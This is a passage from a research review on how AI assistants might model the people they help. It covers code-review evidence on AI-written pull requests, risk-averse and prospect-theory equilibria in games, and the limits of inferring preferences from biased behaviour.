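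This is good evidence that a suggestion can be worth making for what the assistant learns from the reply. But the drafts are closer than the finished versions, and they reveal what the person wants rather than how hard the person finds checking. Neither task tests the prediction that an assistant should learn about ρ by suggesting something slightly too hard to check.

Both tasks also favour the assistant because the simulated people follow its acceptance formula exactly. In the first task, their true ρ is also one of the 36 values the assistant considers. The assistant considers 1,152 kinds of person and the map offers 18 possible suggestions, so one round of planning takes about 1.5 million calculations. For a program with 1,000 possible edits, it would take over 4 billion, and a real program has far more possible edits.

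### The time it takes to say no

In the drafts task, the person refuses about two-thirds of the first suggestions. Each refusal uses up one of the assistant's turns but has no downside for the person, because the score counts only the value of the final version. The effort penalty makes people more likely to refuse, but it is not deducted from the score.

ProSE-Plan's final versions were worth 4.73 on average, against 4.54 for the planner that never tried a draft. But ProSE-Plan needs both suggestions every time, while the other planner finishes after one in about half of the runs. Even a modest penalty for each suggestion the person reads, anything above about 0.4, would make the drafts do more harm than good.

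*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best human evidence on the time spent checking suggestions. It reports two randomised trials with engineers at Meta, in which an AI drafted a patch whenever a reviewer commented on a colleague's code. In the first trial, reviewers who could see the patches spent 6.7% longer examining each change than reviewers who couldn't. The time rose even when they only looked at a patch without approving or rejecting it, and engineers reported feeling obliged to check the patches. In the second trial, the patches stayed collapsed unless a reviewer opened them, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The engineers who wrote the code still saw the patches and applied them about as often.

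Rejecting a suggestion can take a lot of reading. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers had to go through a median of 103 changed lines to determine that an AI-written fix was inadequate. Those fixes were meant to be useful, and suggestions made partly to test the reviewer would add to the load. A designer could subtract a penalty from the planner's score for the reading each suggestion requires, so that the planner tests the reviewer only when the answer is worth their time.

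### Do people refuse large changes?

Programmers now review enough AI-written changes for researchers to check the distance assumption against real decisions. Most of the data come from GitHub, a software development website where AI agents can submit *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes that a project can merge or reject.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents. It found that projects merged larger changes less often, even after controlling for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. This fits the model, but the effect is small. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared merged and unmerged requests from the same collection. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time,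 ignoring ties. Failed automated checks were more strongly associated with not being merged than size was. One maintainer did object as the model predicts: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

Many of these outcomes don't reflect anyone's judgement of the code. Ehsani and colleagues found that 38% of a sample of 600 unmerged requests had received no meaningful human response. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written requests, and visible human participation in about 16%. An assistant that treated every closed request as a refusal would often be learning from requests that nobody had judged.

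A pull request's size may also affect the work of reviewing it more than the decision to accept it. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani et al., 2026) found that the lengths of a request's title and description predicted acceptance better than most measures of its size. Size and spread were more useful for predicting how much discussion a request needed and how long it took. These predictions were all weak, but they are consistent with reviewers putting more work into a large change and then accepting it.

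Counting changed lines is a crude way to measure how hard a suggestion is to check. A reviewer may need to know code that the change doesn't touch. For example, one reviewer told an agent to use a function that already existed elsewhere in the project. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), 6.5% of comments on agent-written requests named existing code outside the change, and such comments were more common in larger projects. Zhu, Katt and Kaski acknowledge that the right measure of distance probably depends on the task, and suggest learning it from data.

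They also acknowledge that real people can give more than two replies. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 of the requests, 30 of which had been merged. In all 30, a reviewer had asked for specific changes and the agent had made them. An assistant learns much more from "Yes, if you fix this" than from a refusal, and may not need some of its tests as a result.

The most serious challenge to the model is that people sometimes accept a suggestion because it is hard to check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and half agreed that they sometimes approve AI-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the number and size of AI-assisted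 changes to tired reviewers and to shallow or missed reviews. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check.

These people are more likely to accept a suggestion by default as the effort of checking it rises, so the penalty in the formula has the wrong sign. The same person might refuse a large change on a quiet day and accept it unchecked before a deadline. But Wu and colleagues provide some support for modelling individuals, having found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between types of work.

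Habits can also change, but the model gives each person a fixed ρ and β. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' code may have improved, but the reviewers may also have become less careful. ProSE-Plan would treat the extra approvals as evidence that these reviewers want the changes or find them easy to check. It could then send them larger changes, which they would be even less likely to read closely.

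## Games in which every learner has human-like attitudes to risk

When an AI sends changes to a reviewer whose habits are drifting, both are learning, and each one's behaviour affects what the other should do. To predict where such a pair will end up, researchers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player has a reason to change. Some researchers now model players that have human-like attitudes to risk and make human-like errors. Their results are mostly mathematical, and nearly all the players in their experiments are programs.

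### Why ordinary equilibria are hard to compute

In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. A hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, but nothing to someone who hunts it alone. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag half the time.

A game this small is easy to solve, but finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable for two-player games in general. A looser solution, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, is easier to find. Players reach it through *no-regret learning*, in which each player keeps adjusting until no single fixed strategy would have done noticeably better in hindsight. But there may be many such equilibria, and some include actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do.

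Nash equilibria also predict people's play poorly, partly because people make mistakes. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player makes noisy-rational choices and allows for the noise in everyone else's. Stag Hunt has one such equilibrium when β = 1, and each player picks stag half the time. When β = 2, it has three, in which each player picks stag 2%, 50% or 98% of the time. How much noise makes a game tractable therefore depends on its payoffs, which the players may not know in advance.

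### Preparing for a worse partner

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, add caution to the noise. Each player prepares for a partner somewhat less helpful than the real one. In one version, a player chooses a strategy π to maximise

min over p of [payoff of π against p + (1/τ) × D(p, q)] + (1/β) × entropy of π.

Here q is the partner's real strategy, p is an imagined one, and D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. A larger τ lowers the penalty for imagining a bad partner, so the player is more cautious. The entropy term produces noisy-rational choice. An equilibrium between two such players is a *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium*, or RQE.

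Solving this for Stag Hunt, with the same β and τ for both hunters, gives:

| β | τ | How often each hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no caution) | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 0 (no caution) | 2%, 50% or 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% |

In the second row, each hunter picks stag 17% of the time but acts as if its partner does so only 11% of the time. Against such a partner, stag is worth about 0.43 and hare 2, and the noisy-rational formula converts this difference into the 17% chance of picking stag. In the last row, caution leaves only the equilibrium in which both players nearly always pick hare, the smaller prize.

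Mazumdar and colleagues prove that no-regret learning finds an RQE of this kind in every two-player matrix game if

τ₁ × τ₂ ≥ β₁ × β₂,

so players who make fewer mistakes have to be more cautious. The payoffs don't appear in the condition. To see why, treat each imagined bad partner as an extra player whose aim is to lower the real player's score. Whatever one gains from the payoff table, the other loses, so the payoffs cancel when their scores are added together. Only the terms for noise and caution remain, and the condition ensures that they curve the right way. The players' average strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium of this enlarged game are then an RQE of the original one.

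The condition can require players to be very cautious. With β and τ both at 2, a hunter picks stag only 31% of the time even if the partner is certain to do so. The condition also becomes stricter with more players, because each player's 1/β must be at least the sum of everyone else's 1/τ. If every player has a β of 1, a shared τ of 1 is enough for two players, but three need a shared τ of 2.

### A fit to real players

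Mazumdar and colleagues also looked at 13 two-player games that people had played in earlier lab studies. In one, a player chooses between a row that pays 200 or 160 and a row that pays 370 or 10, depending on the other player's move. At the Nash equilibrium, both rows pay about 179 on average, so a player who cares only about the average payoff has no preference, while a cautious player prefers the first row.

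For every game, the researchers found settings of β and τ that met the tractability condition and reproduced people's average play to within 1%. The tractable equilibria therefore include behaviour like people's. But the model has four adjustable numbers, and each game provides only two averages to match, one per player. The researchers also did not fit the settings on some games and test them on others, so the result doesn't show that the equilibria would have predicted how people played.

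### Games with many steps

In a Markov game with a known last step, a program can work backwards from that step, treating the value of what follows each state as the payoffs of a matrix game and solving that game for an RQE. Mazumdar and colleagues tried this with two simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. Moves went wrong more often when the agents were close together. With one group of settings, an agent stayed so far out of the other's way that it never reached its goal. With another, both agents reached their goals by a riskier path, and one waited in a corner for the other to pass.

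If the game has no last step, there is nowhere to start working backwards. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, instead start from a guess at the value of every action and improve it repeatedly. They first give conditions under which a matrix game has exactly one RQE, which changes only gradually when the payoffs change. They then prove that the repeated updates converge if the discount factor γ satisfies

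γ ≤ α / (α + 2L × (√A₁ + √A₂)).

A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The constant α measures how strongly noise and caution curve the players' objectives, and L limits how steeply the penalty for imagining a different partner can rise.

This limit is severe. The proof requires a penalty that grows at least as fast as α/2 times the squared distance between two strategies, but no faster than L times the distance. Since strategies can be √2 apart, α can't exceed √2 × L, which keeps γ at or below 0.2 even when each player has only two actions. At 0.2, a reward two steps away counts for 4% of its value. The penalty must also obey the triangle inequality, which rules out the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The published update also assumes that the game's exact transition probabilities are known. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear whether the method works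 with more patient players.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) address games with too many states to list. They describe each situation by a fixed number of features and estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of those features. They prove a bound on how much a player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. The average gain per episode shrinks as the number of episodes grows, down to a level set by the method's approximations.

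An RQE changes gradually as the estimated payoffs change, which helps here. If two hunters can coordinate on one prize worth 1 or another worth 1.01, a small error in the estimates can make a program that computes Nash equilibria switch from one prize to the other, but the same error would change an RQE only slightly.

In a version of Stag Hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, simulated agents with τ at 0.5 or above learned to hunt stag and earned team returns of about 60. Those with τ at 0.05 or below learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When a partner sometimes made a fixed move instead of following its policy, the hare hunters' returns fell little because they had never relied on the partner. Gonzales and colleagues call the low-τ agents more risk-averse, but in their paper's formula caution rises with τ, as it does in Mazumdar and colleagues' work. This makes it hard to attribute the difference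 to a particular amount of caution.

They also tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked. With partners who deviated 30% of the time, the agents labelled moderately risk-averse kept 60% to 80% of their usual score, while agents that used Nash equilibria or noise alone kept less than 40%. Paired with an unfamiliar Nash-trained agent, the moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partner. This is weaker evidence of good teamwork, because the reward for delivering soup goes to the whole team, so an agent that earns more than its partner has probably collected more of the bonuses for intermediate steps. No people played, and a partner who keeps walking in one direction only roughly resembles a person who makes mistakes.

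### When prospect theory leaves no equilibrium

An RQE describes players who are always cautious, but real people sometimes gamble on a long shot, as most of the maze players did. Prospect theory can represent both caution and gambling, but a game whose players follow it may have no ordinary equilibrium.

Nash's guarantee that an equilibrium exists depends on players being willing to randomise. Someone who maximises expected payoff and finds two actions equally good is also content to toss a coin between them. Someone who follows prospect theory may not be. With the theory's standard parameters, a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $176 have the same prospect value, 57.5, but a coin toss between them has a value of only 54.7, because it replaces a certain gain with a 10% chance of nothing. If the only equilibrium requires this player to randomise, they will refuse, and any fixed choice they make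 gives the other player a reason to change theirs.

Mazumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that players are averse to the randomness of their partner and the world, but not to their own. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, instead use *equilibrium in beliefs*, a concept from a thesis by Leclerc. It treats a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what that player will do. I may like the sure $100 and the gamble equally and always choose one of them without randomizing, while you think each is equally likely. Your belief is reasonable as long as every action you consider possible is one of my best choices. Leclerc proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, even when players' reference points depend continuously on how the game is played.

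In one game attributed to Ochs, the first player gets 4 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second. The second player gets 1 if the choices differ. Payoffs are otherwise zero. At the Nash equilibrium, the second player chooses their first action 20% of the time. According to Leclerc, the game has no ordinary equilibrium when players follow prospect theory, but it has an equilibrium in beliefs in which that figure is about 5%.

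### Prospect-theory learners against expected-value learners

Waldner and colleagues simulated this game and six others, each for 50,000 steps. The "AI" learned to maximise its average reward. The "learning human", also a program, learned the same kind of values but used prospect theory with the standard parameters to choose. Its reference point followed its own past payoffs, its expected payoffs or its opponent's payoffs.

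Neither type of learner had a consistent advantage. In single rounds of matching pennies, where the best strategy is to randomise evenly, the AI moved away from even odds and the prospect-theory learner earned more. When both could remember the last two rounds, the learners sometimes chose one side 90% of the time, but their rewards stayed about equal. In Stag Hunt without memory, two AIs settled for hunting hare, while most pairs that included a simulated human hunted stag. In Ochs' game, some pairs came close to the equilibrium in beliefs and others stayed far from it.

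Two of the more striking results have little to do with prospect theory. One comes from a game that is meant to have no equilibrium for prospect-theory players. The simulated players all settled on fixed choices, which Waldner and colleagues take as confirmation. But with the payoffs they print, each player has an action that is better whatever the other does, so ordinary players would also settle on fixed choices, as the two AIs did.

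The other result is from Chicken, in which two players lose 10 each if neither gives way. Two "aware humans", who knew the payoffs and didn't learn, crashed every time. Each assumed that the opponent would see its choice and respond as well as possible, so each expected the other to give way. An expected-value player with the same assumption would also crash.

*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* (Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts prospect theory into a larger learning system, CPT-MADDPG. Some of its neural networks choose actions, and others, called critics, estimate the value of those actions using information about every agent's actions during training. In a predator-prey chase, moderate prospect-theory settings gave the predator occasional bursts of high reward. Extreme settings made its results steadier but lower, and slowed its learning. In simulated auctions, the agents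 bid too much, as people have done in experiments, and their early gains turned into losses.

It is less clear that prospect theory caused these differences. The main algorithm, as published, calculates one prospect-theory score for each batch of experience and uses it to scale the update to the agent's policy. The scaling factor is always positive, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. The algorithm estimates action values with the ordinary method. Other versions in the paper do apply prospect theory to the rewards.

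### What an assistant could use

An assistant could use these equilibria to predict how people who respond to one another will play, and also to infer their attitudes to risk from their choices. Suppose it watches two similar hunters with β = 1 and initially treats them as equally likely to be cautious (τ = 1) or not cautious at all. Cautious hunters pick hare 83% of the time and the others 50%, so seeing one of them pick hare raises the probability that they are cautious to 0.62. This calculation is possible because there is a single equilibrium for each level of caution. At β = 2 with no caution, there are three equilibria, in which the probability of picking hare is 2%, 50% or 98%, so the assistant would also have to infer which one the hunters had reached.

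None of these projects infers how a particular partner decides. Mazumdar and colleagues fit their parameters to group averages, Gonzales and colleagues treat theirs as design choices, and Waldner and colleagues use the standard values for every simulated human. One version of CPT-MADDPG adjusts its parameters during training by shrinking the gap between the agent's prospect-theory estimates and its ordinary ones. This tends to make the agent less like a prospect-theory player and provides no information about how other players decide.

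An equilibrium also describes players who have finished adapting to each other. The simulated learners had tens of thousands of steps to adapt, but an assistant may have to act after two steps. A person who has just met the assistant may still be guessing what it will do, so level-k reasoning or a model of how people learn could predict their next move better than an equilibrium. Even after both have adapted, a person can choose hare out of caution, because their choices are noisy, or because they value stags less. An assistant that inferred only τ would therefore already need to know how noisy the person's choices are and how much they value stags.

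## Can preferences be told apart from biases?

Several explanations can fit the same choices, as with the hunter who settles for hare. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem affects every attempt to infer what someone wants, however much of their behaviour the observer sees.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

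Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π can't rule out any reward function from π alone, because every R satisfies p(R) = π if p ignores the reward and always produces π.

Alice set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the doughnut shop. The natural explanation is that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation. Three odd explanations predict her moves just as well:

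- She wants nothing, and simply moves this way.
- At every moment she wants to make exactly the move she makes, and she always does what she wants.
- At every moment she wants to avoid the move she makes, and she always picks the worst option.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour as a planner p acting on a reward R also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). For example, a rational person who wants to eat well orders the same lunches as an anti-rational person who wants to eat badly but always chooses what they want least. An assistant that mistook the rational person for the anti-rational one would try to make the rational person's meals as bad as possible.

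Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning p and R into −p and −R takes only two minus signs, so both pairs are about equally simple. The odd explanations of Alice may be simpler than the natural one, because they add almost nothing to a description of what she does, whereas a believable explanation also has to specify how far each choice departs from what she wants.

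The point about minus signs holds for any ordinary programming language. The claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by examples of intricate human biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Assuming that passengers aren't anti-rational is uncontroversial, but choosing between plausible explanations is harder.

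### Three reasons to stop for a doughnut

Suppose the self-driving car is about to pass the doughnut shop. A doughnut is available immediately, and lunch is three steps away. The passenger takes over if the loss they see in driving past is greater than their override cost.

| Passenger | Value of doughnut | Value of lunch | k | Loss from driving past | Override cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 − 4/4 = 1 | 0.5 |
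| Fond of doughnuts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearly indifferent | 2.1 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 | 0.05 |

All three passengers take the wheel, and watching more stops at the same junction wouldn't tell them apart. The car might help the weak-willed passenger by avoiding the shop next time, but it should drive the doughnut-lover straight there. For the nearly indifferent passenger, either meal is fine. If the car assumed that this passenger's override cost was 0.5, it would greatly overestimate how much they like doughnuts.

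### Whose plan counts?

Calling the first passenger weak-willed assumes that their earlier plan is what they really want. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin take this position, judging a person's choices from a long-run perspective that gives every later period equal weight. Evans and colleagues built a similar view into their program by treating the undiscounted reward as the true one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) likewise lists hyperbolic discounting among the biases that an AI should correct for. One reason to accept this view is that people regret giving in to temptation and go to some trouble to avoid it, as Beth did with her detour.

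Other economists disagree. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue that the choice at the shop door also counts, unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Robert Sugden doubts that people have consistent preferences underneath their biases.

The weak-willed passenger's two preferences both come from the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, the passenger prefers lunch when the doughnut is more than two steps away and the doughnut when it is closer. A designer needs a reason from outside the formula to favour the long-run preference for lunch.

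People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) separates the normative factors that a modeller imposes from the descriptive ones that a program learns, which makes the designer's role explicit. The case for the long-run plan is strongest when the person has asked for help keeping to it, and much weaker when the assistant has only seen them choose differently at different distances.

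### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can lead a program to infer preferences that a person doesn't have. Shah and colleagues describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, works through the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that they enjoy writing at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behaviour, using a neural network that turns a map and a set of rewards into moves.

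They simulated 12 kinds of people, including hyperbolic discounters and people who were overconfident about their moves, in 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
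|---|---|
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from a rational planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With naive hyperbolic discounters, that program predicted 71% of moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 62% for the best of the other methods, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. So a model can predict someone's choices well and still be useless for working out what they want.

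Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the two successful learning methods scored about 87%, while an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choices scored 98%. The exact planner even scored 96% with naive hyperbolic discounters, although its model of them was wrong. Adding random noise to those people's choices cut its score to 48%. In these mazes, ignoring noise lowered the score more than ignoring hyperbolic discounting did. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about biases.

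### When mistakes reveal more

The short-sighted simulated driver revealed more about its preferences than one who planned further ahead. To see whether other biases have the same effect, Chan and colleagues tested them on 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible sets of rewards. Every kind of bias except an exaggerated response to losses had some strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their preferences than ideal behaviour did.

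A perfectly rational person always turns left, whether left is better by 1 or by 3. With β = 1, a noisy-rational person turns left 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often they make mistakes shows how strongly they prefer left.

This benefit depends on knowing the bias. A difference of 3 with β = 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 1 with β = 3. Chan and colleagues gave the observer the correct model and compared rational behaviour with each bias at its most informative strength. Their result is therefore an upper limit on what an assistant could learn, and they note that nobody can choose which biases a real person has.

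### How wrong can the model be?

An assistant's model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. They prove that for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In the proof, this person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions only at the exact actions the observer saw, which is very unlikely in practice.

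They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's reward. On average over possible demonstrations,

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (error in the model of the person).

The model error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as θ moves away from its best value. When behaviour barely depends on preferences, c is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. One example is the driver who planned seven steps ahead and drove much the same way under all four sets of preferences.

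The theorem requires c to be positive everywhere. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

The researchers tested the theory with simulated people and with recordings of ten real people landing a spacecraft in a video game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad from its behaviour. As they moved their model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell.

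This suggests that better models of people lead to better inferences, but the researchers improved their model by mixing in the correct answer. A theory from behavioural economics might not bring a model closer to the truth as steadily. The researchers also assumed that enough data would identify the reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

The bound is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that inference with a wrong model can be worse than no inference. Treating a very short-sighted person as noisy-rational is a large modelling error, and the bound allows the resulting error in the inferred reward to be large too.

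### A captain who allows for mistakes

Standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes rules out a person's true rewards. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. Entering shark-infested water costs 100. The best route to A passes close to the sharks, and the captain, who is tired and prone to mistakes, heads for B instead. The standard method keeps only rewards under which no other route scores better than the one the captain took. Under the captain's true rewards, the route to A scores better than the route to B, so the method discards those rewards, even with unlimited data.

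In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the person collects it. *Concave-utility* reinforcement learning lets the score be any concave function of how often the person visits each state and takes each action there. Such a function can represent risk aversion or the mental effort of departing from a habit.

For example, at the junction at the start of the car trip, turning left is worth 1 more than turning right. The passenger's habit is to turn each way half the time, and departing from that habit takes effort equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from it. The best compromise is to turn left 73% of the time. An ordinary maximiser would mix the two turns only if they were equally good, so someone using the standard method would conclude that the passenger has no preference.

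Çelikok and colleagues solve this by treating the problem as a game. The players are a large crowd of copies of the passenger, and each turn becomes less attractive as more of them take it. When 73% turn left, the crowding penalty is ln(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, for left and ln(0.27/0.5), or −0.62, for right. Left is then worth 1 − 0.38 and right is worth 0 + 0.62. Both equal 0.62, so no one gains by switching. This is an equilibrium of a *mean-field game*, a game with so many players that no individual affects the crowd's overall behaviour.

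Inferring the reward now means finding payoffs that make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. If dᴱ is the observed pattern of visits and R(dᴱ) the payoffs when the crowd follows it, the possible rewards are those for which

max over d of [d · R(dᴱ)] − dᴱ · R(dᴱ) = 0.

The left-hand side is the most that one member of the crowd could gain by behaving differently. Çelikok and colleagues prove that this set contains every reward that explains the behaviour, including the true one.

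The set is still large. If the penalty for effort is twice as large and left is worth 2 more than right, the passenger also turns left 73% of the time. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) that if every payoff is zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium, so the modeller has to restrict the payoffs in advance. The work on concave utilities is purely theoretical and does not guarantee how close the inferred set is to the correct one when the observer has a limited number of demonstrations.

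### Helping, harming and pleasing oneself

A further difficulty is that people may care about each other's rewards. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) note that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate someone. In their model of a two-player game, each player maximises their own *intrinsic reward* plus λ times the other's. A positive λ means altruism, a negative one means hostility, and zero means pure self-interest.

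Suppose a cook turns on the radio in a shared kitchen. The music is worth 1 to a colleague who enjoys it and −1 to another who dislikes it.

| Cook | Own enjoyment | λ | Value with the colleague who likes music | Value with the colleague who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

With the music-lover, all three cooks have the same reason to turn on the radio. If leaving it off is worth 0 and β is 1, each cook turns it on 73% of the time. With the other colleague, the first cook turns it on 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third 95%.

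Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each player in two different groups is enough to identify λ exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided the groups behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the players have reached a quantal response equilibrium, know one another's intrinsic rewards and have the same λ with everyone. This last assumption would be wrong for someone who is kind to friends and hostile to rivals.

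They tested the idea with three simulated chefs, working two at a time, in a version of Overcooked. Their method estimated λ with an error of 0.008 from data on all three pairings and 0.076 from the same amount of data on only one, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. A rival method given data on one pairing was so wrong about the chefs that making its AI more "altruistic" didn't help the partner and sometimes made things worse.

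No people took part, and each method received a million time steps of play. The model also has no separate term for manipulation. It treats someone who does a favour to gain something later as self-interested, and because the players already know what the others want, it can't represent players deceiving one another about what they want.

### What each remedy can remove

**Varied environments** help with some of these ambiguities. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Skalse and Abate's undetectable rewards and penalties for entering and leaving a street also exist for noisy-rational people who discount exponentially. Observing the person in places where the same actions have different consequences can expose them. An early choice of meals would also separate the weak-willed passenger from the doughnut-lover, as it did passengers A and B. But changing the environment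 never rules out the anti-rational mirror image, whose choices match the person's in every environment. Adding more choices within a task of the kind Skalse and Abate's theorem covers also doesn't remove the ambiguity they proved for people who don't discount exponentially.

Probing can distinguish a strong preference from a low override cost. If the car made taking over slightly harder, raising the override cost by 0.2, the nearly indifferent passenger would stop overriding, while the other two would continue. The probe wouldn't show which of those two is weak-willed.

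*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) shows that the value of a probe depends on the type of bias. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but a diner remembers 40% of the bad meals as good. This diner remembers 70% of the meals as good, so they return as often as an unbiased diner would to a restaurant where 70% of the meals are good. An observer who sees only the diner's choices, and doesn't know how good the food is, can only guess which diner they are watching.

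Biechy and colleagues propose testing for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making an option the person believes is good fail several times in a row. Suppose two diners have each had eight good meals and two bad ones at a restaurant, and both then get ten bad meals. The unbiased diner's estimate of the chance of a good meal falls from 80% to 40%. If the biased diner remembers all ten bad meals as good, their estimate rises to 90%, and they keep coming back. The test can fail for someone whose bias doesn't depend on their beliefs. A diner who overlooks some good meals but always notices bad ones would react to the ten bad meals just as an unbiased diner would. The test also requires giving the person ten bad meals, so an assistant would need a good reason to run it.

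Direct questions can rule out the mirror image if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. They can also reveal a goal that the person rarely achieves. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and Chan and colleagues warn that the biases in people's behaviour may also affect their reports. At home, Alice might ask to go to the café, but at the shop door she might ask for a doughnut. Asking her in both places would reveal the conflict, but the assistant would still need a rule for which answer to follow.

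**Prior knowledge of rewards** lets an assistant study how a person plans separately from what they want. In tennis, for example, an analyst can reasonably assume that the server wants to win, and Rawat and Rust note that knowing this reward makes it easier to infer a player's beliefs. The assistant can then apply what it has learned to tasks where the reward is unknown, as Shah and colleagues' most successful method did. This works only if the person plans the same way in both tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

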